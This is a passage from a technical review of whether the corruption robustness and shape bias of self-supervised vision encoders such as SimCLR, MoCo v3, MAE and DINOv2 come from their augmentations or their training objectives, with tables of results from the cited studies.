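The encoders in these comparisons differ in their image augmentation as well as their use of labels. SimCLR and DINO train entirely on randomly cropped, recolored and blurred pictures, while a standard supervised ResNet-50 usually trains on pictures that are only cropped and flipped. If training on blurred pictures helps a network recognize blurred pictures, the label-free encoder has an advantage that doesn't come from the absence of labels. Researchers who take this view accept that some label-free encoders withstand distortion better, but they expect a supervised network to do equally well once it trains on the same altered pictures.

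### SimCLR's augmentations

Chen and colleagues produce each view in four steps, with new random choices each time. The last column of the table is inferred from what each step does to a picture, not measured.

| Step | Setting | Closest corruptions in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Keeps 8% to 100% of the area, stretches it slightly and rescales it to 224 by 224 pixels | Pixelation and mild blur, when a small crop is enlarged |
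| Flip | Mirrors half of the views left to right | None |
| Color distortion | Shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in 80% of views, then turns 20% of views gray | Brightness and contrast, partly fog |
| Gaussian blur | Blurs half of the views, from barely to clearly visible | Defocus blur, partly the other blurs |

Of SimCLR's augmentations, color distortion most resembles the corruptions in ImageNet-C. At the default strength it multiplies contrast by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8, so a view can keep as little as a fifth of its contrast. The rules of ImageNet-C bar training on its brightness and contrast corruptions, yet SimCLR changes both properties in most of its views. Chen and colleagues also tried a broader recipe that includes motion blur, one of the 15 test corruptions. No step adds noise, snow, frost or compression. Judging by resemblance alone, SimCLR should gain on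 contrast, brightness and blur, and hardly at all on noise.

SimCLR needs the color distortion because two crops of one picture usually have similar colors, so a network could match them by their color histograms without recognizing anything. In runs of 100 epochs, accuracy under a linear probe rose from 59.6% with the weakest color distortion to 63.2% at full strength, and to 64.5% with blur added. For a supervised ResNet-50, the same changes lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7% and then 75.4%. Longer training made up the loss but brought no real gain. People training supervised networks for clean accuracy therefore have good reason to leave these augmentations out, so a comparison of publicly available encoders will tend to mix the effects of labels and augmentation.

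### Contrastive encoders under twelve distortions

The 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which found no gain in robustness outside SimCLR, tested eight contrastive ResNet-50 encoders, each with a linear classifier on top. There was one each from InsDis, MoCo, MoCo v2, PIRL and InfoMin, and three from SimCLR, at one, two and four times the normal width. The study compared them with 24 supervised networks, from AlexNet to recent convolutional designs. People had already classified pictures with the same distortions, and they gave over 130,000 answers in total, including those from tests of shape and texture.

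Across the twelve distortions, the self-supervised models mostly stayed within the range of the supervised ones. SimCLR did much better than the rest on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, which keeps fine detail but removes coarse light and dark areas. SimCLR's augmentations include contrast changes, which could explain the low-contrast gain, but they don't include uniform noise. They also include blur, but Geirhos and colleagues did not single out blur as one of the gains.

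SimCLR also relied less on texture than most of the other self-supervised encoders, which had the strong texture bias typical of supervised networks. When shape and texture conflicted, its three versions classified images by texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of the answers that matched either one. But the figure for Inception-v3, a supervised network, was 60.7%, so a network trained with labels can also have this level of shape bias.

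Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether networks fail on the same pictures. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time will agree by chance on 68% of pictures, counting both shared successes and shared failures. Error consistency measures agreement beyond that level:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

where $o$ is the observed agreement and $e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two networks agree on 84% of pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.5. On silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with conflicting cues, supervised and label-free networks were as consistent with each other as networks within either group. This is hard to square with the idea that removing labels produces a very different kind of feature, although none of these pictures had noise, blur or fog.

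The study did not show whether SimCLR's advantage came from its objective or its augmentations, because none of the supervised networks in the comparison had been trained with those augmentations.

### Supervised networks trained on SimCLR's views

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues made the missing comparison a year later in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and compared the results with 85,120 answers, most of them new, from 90 people. The sets included the earlier twelve distortions, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylized pictures and pictures with conflicting cues. The table gives average accuracy over all 17 sets for the contrastive encoders and three supervised networks.

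| Network | Training | Accuracy on altered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, four times the width | Label-free | 67.7 |
| SimCLR, twice the width | Label-free | 64.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | Supervised | 62.1 |
| SimCLR, normal width | Label-free | 59.6 |
| MoCo v2 | Label-free | 57.1 |
| InfoMin | Label-free | 57.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Supervised | 56.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 55.9 |
| MoCo | Label-free | 50.2 |
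| PIRL | Label-free | 48.9 |
| InsDis | Label-free | 46.8 |

SimCLR at normal width beats the supervised ResNet-50 by 3.7 points, even though it is about seven points less accurate on clean ImageNet images. This looks like a real advantage in robustness, but the three oldest contrastive methods fall well below the supervised network, so a contrastive objective alone cannot produce it.

Geirhos and colleagues then compared SimCLR with supervised networks trained on the same crops, color distortions and blur. They tested networks of normal width and networks four times as wide. On the distorted pictures, the supervised networks behaved just like SimCLR. They attribute SimCLR's good results largely to its augmentations and report no extra benefit from the contrastive objective.

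Whether this counts as equal robustness depends on clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that normal-width supervised networks trained on SimCLR's augmentations reach 76.3% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. If the two then have the same accuracy under distortion, SimCLR has lost less accuracy, and a measure such as effective robustness could still favor it. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the distortion tests use only 16 broad classes. A network that confuses two breeds of terrier makes an error on ImageNet but still gets "dog" right, so a gap of seven points over 1,000 classes may be much smaller over 16. The wide networks mostly avoid this problem because their clean accuracies are similar, at 78.3% with labels and 76.5% without. Their results under distortion also match. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the augmentation view, since architecture,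 augmentation and clean accuracy are all equal or nearly so.

The comparison still covers only one pair, and its tests differ from those in ImageNet-C. Uniform noise, low contrast and low-pass filtering have close counterparts there, but rotation, false colors and several other distortions do not. The result also covers only one contrastive method. MAE trains well with random crops alone, so any robustness it has needs a different explanation.

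Changing the training objective can also improve robustness, even if switching from labels to SimCLR's contrastive loss appears not to. When Zhong and colleagues trained a supervised network to spread out its features, its accuracy under gamma distortion and shuffling rose, even though the training images were unchanged.

### Augmentation and texture bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already reached a similar conclusion about shape and texture. They varied the augmentations of a supervised ResNet-50 one at a time and measured its shape bias. They also supplied the supervised networks that Geirhos and colleagues later used for the matched comparison.

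Random cropping pushed the network toward texture. Its shape bias was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with center crops, probably because a random crop often cuts off part of the object's outline but preserves textures such as fur. Adding changes of appearance to random crops raised shape bias, to 25.2% with blur, 25.8% with color distortion and 30.7% with Gaussian noise. SimCLR therefore combines random crops, which favor texture, with color distortion and blur, which favor shape.

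The effects added up, and color distortion, blur and noise together raised shape bias to 36.1%. Hermann and colleagues then kept at least 64% of the image in each crop, applied the augmentations more often and trained for longer, which raised shape bias to 62.2%. These networks were all trained with labels, and clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1% over the whole series.

They also compared training objectives on the same architecture, freezing the encoder and training new classification layers on top of it for each objective. Exemplar trains the encoder to represent altered copies of an image similarly, much as SimCLR does, but with weaker augmentation. BigBiGAN trains an encoder together with an image generator. The table reports shape and texture answers as shares of all answers.

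| ResNet-50 pretraining | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised, SimCLR's augmentations | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 | 76.3 |
| SimCLR | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 | 69.2 |
| Rotation prediction | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 | 44.4 |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9 | 17.7 | 37.7 | 55.4 |
| Exemplar | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 | 41.8 |

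SimCLR's shape bias is 15 points higher than that of the ordinary supervised network, but a supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentations has an even higher shape bias. Without that second supervised network, the whole 15-point difference would have seemed to come from training without labels.

The objective does have some effect. Rotation prediction raised shape bias by about ten points, whereas rotating a supervised network's training images left it unchanged (19.4% compared with 19.5%). Predicting the angle therefore matters here, which agrees with what Kucer and colleagues found for adversarial training. But the rotation encoder's shape bias rose because it chose the texture class much less often, while it chose the shape class hardly more often than the supervised network did. It was also far less accurate on ordinary images. The network trained with labels and SimCLR's augmentations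 chose the shape class much more often, which is a more convincing sign that it learned to use shape.

Hermann and colleagues tested their networks trained with augmentation on sketches and stylized pictures, not on images corrupted by noise, blur or weather. Their results show where texture bias comes from, but are relevant to corruption error only to the extent that texture bias is correlated with it.

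### Similarity between augmentations and corruptions

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that augmentation remains a dominant way to improve corruption robustness. Augmentation might teach a network to handle altered images in general, or only alterations similar to those it saw in training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found strong evidence for the narrower effect in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*.

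They needed a way to measure how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. For this they took a network trained with ordinary augmentation and recorded how a transformation $t$ changes its features on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

where $\hat{f}(x)$ is the feature vector of picture $x$. Two transformations are similar if they shift the features in a similar way. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

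$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of alterations from the scheme and $c$ runs over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the closest alteration in the sample, not the average one, because rare examples are often enough. In a trial with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur as training augmentations, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had impulse noise.

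Mintun and colleagues built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic operations, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Schemes closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was a clear exception. None of the basic operations was a blur, but one shifts the picture sideways, and several shifted copies laid over each other look like motion blur. Schemes with that operation came close to motion blur and did better on it. Leaving the test corruptions out of training, as the benchmark's rules require, therefore does not prevent a network from training on images that resemble them.

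They then made a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from ten corruptions that are very different from those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network trained with default augmentation. The table shows the errors of a ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AutoAugment applies a learned set of alterations, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints pictures in the style of paintings.

| Added augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Gain (points) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain (points) |
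|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | – | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 3.1 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 5.7 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but only AugMix keeps much of its gain on a new benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a broad mix of alterations is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. Networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new benchmark. A small vision transformer, for example, had 44.5% error on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new benchmark.

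These networks were all trained with labels, so their results apply to SimCLR only by analogy. If SimCLR's advantage over an ordinary supervised network comes from its augmentations resembling the test corruptions, that advantage should shrink on ImageNet-C-bar.

Image augmentation doesn't easily explain SimCLR's gain on uniform noise, since none of SimCLR's four augmentation steps adds noise. One of the steps could still resemble noise in feature space without looking like it. Glass blur, for example, turned out to behave more like noise than like blur, probably because it swaps neighboring pixels at random. SimCLR also did well on high-pass images, which contain little besides high frequencies. This counts against another possible explanation, that blurred views teach a network to do without high frequencies, where much of the noise lies. Supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations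 showed the same gains, so the augmentations seem to be responsible, even if nobody has a good explanation of how they help with noise.

### Augmentation compared with algorithm

Self-supervised methods have changed their augmentations almost as often as their losses. In *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024) trained six joint-embedding methods with five sets of augmentations and measured their ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe. BYOL's set differs from SimCLR's mainly by adding solarization, which inverts the brightest pixels. Multi-crop adds small crops to the large ones.

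| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo v2 | SwAV | DINO | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 43.6 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 21.4 | 49.8 | 65.1 |
| Crop and color | 65.4 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR's set | 68.7 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 74.2 |
| BYOL's set | 69.5 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| Multi-crop | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |

Going from crops alone to multi-crop raised accuracy by an average of 23 points, and going from SimCLR's set of augmentations to multi-crop raised it by five. Changes to the algorithm raised accuracy less. A slowly updated teacher added 1.8 points on average and a prediction network added 0.3, although BYOL failed completely without the prediction network. Morningstar and colleagues conclude that the training loss matters little once the other components are well tuned.

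The top row shows that this conclusion is less general. With crops alone, BYOL reached 65.8% and SwAV 21.4%, a gap of 44 points between two label-free methods. With multi-crop, all six methods are within seven points of each other. Rich augmentation shrinks differences between objectives that are very large without it, so how much of the gain is credited to the objective depends on which augmentations the comparison holds fixed.

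In this comparison, Morningstar and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean pictures and included no supervised network. Their work therefore cannot show how much robustness comes from augmentation, though it does show that comparing label-free methods with different augmentations is a poor way to judge their objectives. Switching from SimCLR's augmentations to BYOL's, which add solarization, raised clean accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. But Mintun and colleagues found that solarizing pictures brings a training scheme closer to impulse noise, so a small change in augmentation could matter more on a corruption benchmark than on clean pictures.

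### Joint-embedding training with crops alone

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) showed in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* that a joint-embedding method can do without color distortion and blur at a large scale. Researchers can therefore test its robustness with those two influences removed. They trained DINOv2 in four ways. The original recipe recolors and blurs each view separately. A "shared" version applies the same color changes and blur to all views of a picture. A third uses only crops with random rescaling, and the fourth uses only crops at a fixed scale. All four also hide patches of the picture, because DINOv2 combines self-distillation with the prediction of masked features.

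The shared version still gives the network a greater variety of pictures, but no longer trains it to produce the same features for a red and a gray version of one car. The features did become somewhat less alike across altered copies, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 compared with 0.69 for the original version. Even so, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was well above 80% for both versions with each of three pretraining sets. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the training data, and that it becomes much less important with enough real pictures. A large vision transformer trained on ImageNet-22k, which is about ten times the size of standard ImageNet, reached 84.0% with only fixed-scale crops and masking.

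This answers the claim that joint-embedding methods work only because of hand-made augmentations, but not the claim about robustness. Moutakanni and colleagues list test sets of ordinary objects, places, satellite pictures, medical scans and several other domains, but no benchmark of noise, blur or weather. A model trained without color distortion and blur may be accurate on clean images and still not be robust to corruptions. Hermann and colleagues found that SimCLR's augmentations changed the clean accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 by half a point but nearly doubled its shape bias. Testing the four DINOv2 versions on ImageNet-C would show directly how much of their robustness depends on the same augmentations.

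## The case that contrastive models use shape and masked-image models use texture

Augmentation explains much about SimCLR and its relatives, which train on recolored and blurred pictures, but little about masked image modeling, which needs hardly any augmentation. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed that contrastive and masked-image models differ because of their losses. On their account, contrastive learning teaches a network to use the shapes of objects, which they link to low spatial frequencies, and masked image modeling teaches it to use texture, which they link to high frequencies. If so, fine-grained noise should hurt a masked-image model more than a contrastive one.

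The study compared two vision transformers of the same design, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. One was trained with MoCo v3, representing contrastive learning, and the other with SimMIM, representing masked image modeling. Like MAE, SimMIM predicts missing pixels, but its encoder also processes placeholders for the hidden patches, and it has a shallow prediction head instead of a decoder.

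### Attention distance and mutual information

A vision transformer consists of layers in which every patch collects information from the others, a step called self-attention. The patch that collects is the query, and the patches that supply information are the keys. For each query $q$, the layer computes weights $\pi(k|q)$ over all keys $k$, which add up to 1. Attention distance is the average distance between query and key under these weights:

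$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q} \sum_{k} \pi(k|q)\, \lVert \mathrm{pos}(q) - \mathrm{pos}(k) \rVert$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and pos is a patch's position in the picture. Park and colleagues found a much larger distance in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, above all in the later layers. A large distance alone doesn't show that a network uses shape, since a layer that averaged the whole picture evenly would have one too. The better evidence is a set of attention maps for sample pictures, in which the later layers of MoCo v3 picked out the outline of the object, while SimMIM's attention stayed close to the query or went to similar-looking patches.

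The maps also showed that MoCo v3 produced almost the same outline for two queries in different parts of the picture. To measure this, Park and colleagues computed the normalized mutual information between queries and keys,

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy, and every query has probability $1/N$. If all queries have the same attention map, knowing the query says nothing about the key and the value is 0. If each patch attends only to itself, the value is 1. In an invented case between these extremes, each of the 196 patches spreads its attention evenly over its own quarter of the picture. The mutual information is then $\log 4$, both entropies are $\log 196$, and the NMI is 0.26.

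MoCo v3 had much lower values than SimMIM in the later layers, although a few of its early attention heads (parallel units within a layer) had values close to 1. When the attention maps are nearly identical, all patches of a picture receive nearly the same update. MoCo v3 therefore moves whole pictures apart in feature space but hardly separates the patches within a picture, and SimMIM does the reverse. Park and colleagues use this to explain why contrastive encoders do better under a linear probe and masked encoders do better after fine-tuning at large sizes. An experiment supports their explanation: restricting MoCo v3's attention to small neighborhoods lowered its accuracy under a linear probe and raised it after fine-tuning.

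DINO and a variant of SimCLR resembled MoCo v3 on both attention measures, and BEiT and MAE resembled SimMIM. The tests of shape and noise below cover only MoCo v3 and SimMIM.

### Fourier amplitude of the features

Park and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the features across the grid of patches and compared the log amplitudes at the highest and lowest frequencies. High frequencies were much weaker in MoCo v3. They concluded that contrastive learning mainly uses global structure and that masked image modeling uses narrow structures and fine textures.

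The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion. In a grid of 16-pixel patches, the fastest possible variation alternates from one patch to the next and repeats every 32 pixels, while sensor noise varies from pixel to pixel. A strong high-frequency amplitude in the features therefore means that neighboring patches have different features, as the attention results also suggest. It doesn't show which frequencies in the image produced those features, because a single patch's features can represent a fine texture or a coarse edge.

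### Stylized pictures and band-limited noise

To test reliance on shape more directly, Park and colleagues used linear probes on the encoders to classify the repainted images in Stylized ImageNet. MoCo v3 relied on shape more than a supervised vision transformer did, and SimMIM relied on it less.

In their last test, they added random noise from a narrow band of frequencies to the pictures themselves and measured how far accuracy on ImageNet fell. Frequencies run from 0 to $\pi$, where $\pi$ means that brightness alternates with every pixel, and each band was $0.1\pi$ wide. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which follows the same procedure, shows that noise centered on $0.15\pi$ gently varies the brightness of the picture and noise centered on $0.95\pi$ looks like fine grain.

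MoCo v3 withstood high-frequency noise well, while SimMIM lost considerably more accuracy. Park and colleagues plot the drops without giving numbers, so their result supports the ranking better than it does the size of the gap. The models were also not compared at matched accuracy, since SimMIM had lower clean accuracy under a linear probe, but it still lost more from that lower starting point. After fine-tuning, when clean accuracies are usually much closer, the same ranking held for both stylized images and noise, with a much smaller gap.

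Of all these measurements, the noise test has the most direct connection to ImageNet-C. Still, it involves one encoder from each family.

### Image-level and patch-level losses

Park and colleagues trace the differences to what each loss scores. A contrastive loss compares one summary vector per picture. Two random crops of a dog may share little except the dog, so the summary must capture something about the object as a whole. A masked loss scores each hidden patch separately, and the most useful information for predicting a patch of fur is often the fur next to it.

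The argument that masked-image models use texture depends on how much of the image the mask leaves visible. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) cites the opposite expectation, that heavy masking pushes a network toward global structure, which is why MAE hides so many patches. Both expectations are plausible, and we can't tell from the design of the loss alone which effect is stronger.

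A more serious difficulty is that Park and colleagues did not train the two methods with the same augmentations, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the augmentations. MoCo v3 trains on recolored and blurred views, and SimMIM does not. Matching a blurred view to a sharp one encourages an encoder to ignore fine detail, whatever the level at which its loss operates. Hermann and colleagues raised the shape bias of a supervised network with the same kinds of augmentation, and SimCLR's share of texture answers was no lower than augmentation could explain.

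### Important layers and MAE's decoder

The two families also build up useful features at different depths. Park and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every layer. SimMIM had higher probe accuracy in the early layers, and MoCo v3 had higher accuracy in the later ones. MoCo v3's accuracy kept rising with depth, while SimMIM's fell toward the end, and SimMIM's best layer was less accurate than MoCo v3's.

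They checked this by resetting some layers to random values before fine-tuning. Resetting early layers hurt SimMIM more than it hurt MoCo v3, but resetting later layers hurt SimMIM only slightly. Each result comes from a single run, and both methods used the same fine-tuning settings.

SimMIM's shallow prediction head likely explains the decline in its last layers. If the head is too small to turn features back into pixels by itself, the last encoder layers take over part of that work. Those layers also reduced the high frequencies in SimMIM's features. MAE has a separate decoder for reconstruction. When Park and colleagues ran a pretrained MAE without masking, its later encoder layers, except the last, preserved high frequencies, while the decoder favored low ones, which fits the blurred pictures it produces. After pretraining, MAE discards the decoder, and with it the layers most specialized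 in reconstruction, while SimMIM keeps encoder layers that do part of this work. This is one reason SimMIM results may not apply to MAE.

If contrastive learning mainly improves the later layers and masked image modeling the earlier ones, training with both might combine their strengths. Park and colleagues tried the simplest version,

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{masked}} + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{contrastive}}$$

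With $\lambda = 0.2$, the early layers behaved like SimMIM's, with strong high frequencies and attention that depended on the query, and the later layers behaved like MoCo v3's. Accuracy on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs, was 68.8%, compared with 66.2% for the contrastive loss alone and 62.1% for the masked loss alone. Combining the losses also improved ImageNet accuracy with both linear probing and fine-tuning. Park and colleagues did not report how the combined model performed on noisy or stylized images, so it is unclear whether the contrastive term also made the encoder more robust.

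### Masked image modeling as the matching of two views

Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, had drawn a less sharp line between the families a year earlier. They argue that MAE also matches two views of a picture, namely the visible patches and the hidden ones. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 on visible patches and 0 on hidden ones, $f$ the encoder and $d$ the decoder. In this notation, MAE's loss is

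$$L = \lVert \left(d(f(x \odot m)) - x\right) \odot (1-m) \rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Suppose that the encoder keeps enough information for a second decoder $d'$ to recover the hidden patches from their own features. Its output can then replace $x$:

$$L \approx \lVert \left(d(f(x \odot m)) - d'(f(x \odot (1-m)))\right) \odot (1-m) \rVert^2$$

The loss now compares the features of two complementary views, and the decoders are part of the similarity measure. On this reading, MAE learns features that stay stable when parts of a picture are missing, just as SimCLR learns features that stay stable when colors change. Kong and Zhang found that MAE's features for masked and complete pictures were very similar, even with many patches missing, which was not true of MoCo v3 or supervised training.

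Kong and Zhang also built two variants, R-MAE and C-MAE. R-MAE trains on a relaxed form of the second equation. C-MAE drops the decoder and applies a contrastive loss to the features of individual patches. It also needed color distortion, for the same reason as SimCLR. After 400 epochs of pretraining, followed by fine-tuning, C-MAE reached 83.1% on ImageNet and MAE reached 83.2%. Kong and Zhang infer that masking matters more than how the loss measures similarity.

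The models' ranking by shape bias is harder to reconcile with Park and colleagues' explanation. The supervised transformer had the lowest shape bias, followed by MAE and R-MAE. MoCo v3 and C-MAE had the highest, at similar levels.

| Encoder | What the loss compares | Color distortion | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Features of whole pictures | Yes | Higher |
| C-MAE | Features of single patches | Yes | Higher |
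| MAE | Pixels of single patches | No | Lower |
| R-MAE | Decoded pixels of single patches | No | Lower |

C-MAE has a patch-level loss and masks parts of the image, yet its shape bias is about the same as MoCo v3's, so the higher shape bias doesn't require an image-level loss. Kong and Zhang suspect that MAE learns more texture because its target is the original image. The table is consistent with their explanation, but color distortion would explain the results equally well, since the two encoders that match features are also the two trained on distorted colors. Kong and Zhang added color distortion to MAE and found no gain in accuracy, but they don't report that version's shape bias, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

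With longer training, all the masked encoders relied more on texture. Kong and Zhang think that a masked encoder learns to complete object shapes within a few epochs, then learns texture for the rest of training. If they are right, a masked model's balance between shape and texture changes during training, and researchers comparing models have to state how long the training lasted.

### The position of supervised training

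In both studies, MoCo v3 ranks above the masked models that predict pixels. The supervised transformer ranks between the two families in Park and colleagues' study but below both in Kong and Zhang's. Several differences between the studies could explain this discrepancy.

Training length is the most likely explanation for the difference, since masked models drift toward texture as they train. Kong and Zhang trained their masked encoders for 100 or 400 epochs, which they acknowledge is much shorter than usual (the original MAE trained for 1,600). Park and colleagues mostly used the officially released models. A short-trained MAE could have a higher shape bias than a supervised network, and a long-trained SimMIM a lower one, even if the two methods were otherwise identical. But the methods also differ in design, since SimMIM's last layers partly act as a decoder.

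The supervised baselines may also differ between studies. Kong and Zhang trained theirs for 100 epochs with their fine-tuning settings, and Park and colleagues may have trained their supervised transformer differently. Hermann and colleagues found that the shape bias of supervised networks varied widely with how they were trained, so "more shape-biased than supervised training" can mean quite different things depending on the baseline.

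The results may also differ because of how the models were evaluated. Park and colleagues drew their main conclusions from linear probes and found smaller differences after fine-tuning. Kong and Zhang don't specify which they used for shape bias, though they mainly used fine-tuning in the rest of their study. Fine-tuning trains the network on labels, which weakens the influence of pretraining. In another experiment, Kong and Zhang pretrained MAE on a single picture for five epochs. After fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, it reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for a network without pretraining and 83.1% for MAE pretrained on all of ImageNet for 100 epochs. An encoder cannot learn the textures of a thousand classes from one picture, so much of what pretraining contributes to a fine-tuned MAE must be something other than texture. The model's preference for texture or shape may come largely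 from fine-tuning.

### Doubts about the measurement of shape bias

Even where the studies agree that contrastive models are more shape-biased than masked-image models, the contrastive models are less shape-biased than humans. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that its baseline contrastive models relied on texture rather than shape in most of their decisions on images where the two cues conflicted.

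Such pictures may not measure what they are meant to. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed them to people, who named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. When all labels were allowed, the top prediction of ImageNet networks matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. A preference computed from so few correct predictions is a weak basis for ranking models.

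Kim and colleagues therefore separated the cues. Their test, REFINED-BIAS, shows either white outlines on black or rearranged scraps of an object's surface, from classes that people recognize easily by one or the other. It scores the rank of the correct label among all labels:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$. A correct first choice counts 1 and a correct second choice 0.5. Shape preference is the score for shape divided by the sum of the scores for shape and texture.

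Kim and colleagues compared a supervised ResNet-50 with three label-free ones trained to match views. They classed all three as contrastive, although one, DINO, is not strictly so. The older test found no significant difference in shape preference ($p = 0.684$), while their new test found a shift toward shape in the label-free networks ($p = 0.009$). This supports the first half of the claim by Park and colleagues, but less independently than it appears, because Kim and colleagues assumed from the start that contrastive learning favors shape and counted agreement with that assumption as evidence that their test works. The supervised network was also trained with random crops alone, without the color distortion and blur used for the label-free networks, and the comparison included no masked models.

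The division between shape and texture may be too coarse. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removes one kind of information at a time and measures how well a network still classifies the image. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.80 without texture and 0.83 without global shape, but only 0.28 without local shape, such as small contours and parts. Earlier tests may therefore have counted some reliance on local shape as reliance on texture. This also affects the frequency argument, because the sharp edges of small parts need high frequencies. A masked model that is sensitive to fine detail might be using small shapes instead of textures.

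### Newer measurements on MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests both families without using image classification. For each of 25 frozen vision transformers, a linear probe was trained on ordinary photographs to predict whether a patch belongs to the main object or the background. The probe was then tested on versions of the test photographs in which random textures or colors filled the original outlines. If the features depended on texture, accuracy would fall sharply. The table gives the results for the encoders trained entirely without labels and two supervised designs, in the base (B) and large (L) sizes.

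| Encoder | Pretraining | Natural pictures (%) | Random textures (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | Masked | 97.9 | 95.9 | 2.0 |
| MAE-L | Masked | 98.1 | 94.7 | 3.4 |
| DINO-B | Self-distillation | 97.5 | 93.9 | 3.6 |
| DINOv2-B | Self-distillation and masking | 96.2 | 93.3 | 2.9 |
| DINOv2-L | Self-distillation and masking | 96.8 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| DINOv3-B | Builds on DINOv2 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 1.6 |
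| DINOv3-L | Builds on DINOv2 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 0.7 |
| DeiT III-B | Supervised | 97.9 | 94.0 | 3.9 |
| DeiT III-L | Supervised | 98.2 | 94.6 | 3.6 |
| AugReg-B | Supervised | 97.2 | 89.8 | 7.4 |
| AugReg-L | Supervised | 97.1 | 90.9 | 6.2 |

MAE-B lost less accuracy than DINO-B, whereas a masked model that depended on texture should have lost more. The study found no significant difference between its masked and self-distilled groups on these pictures, although the masked group also includes encoders trained on labels or captions.

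High scores on the retextured pictures don't necessarily require information about shape. Given the true outlines, a rule that picks out the object by the area of its region scores 94.4%. But in a further test with random shapes on a background, the same rule scores only 66.0%, while MAE-B scores 95.0% and DINO-B 95.1%. Both encoders evidently represent outlines in a form that a linear probe can decode.

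This need not contradict Park and colleagues. The figure-ground probes used whichever layer worked best, usually one near the middle, and made predictions for single patches, while Park and colleagues tested which cue a classifier uses to label the whole image. MAE may well represent an object's outline in its middle layers and still give a linear classifier features that make texture easier to use than shape for identifying the class. But the newer result does rule out the stronger claim that masked image modeling fails to learn shape.

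DINOv2 also relied more on shape than on texture at all three sizes that Kim and colleagues tested, both on their own images and on the older ones with conflicting cues. Its training also includes masking, so this result cannot be attributed to either loss alone.

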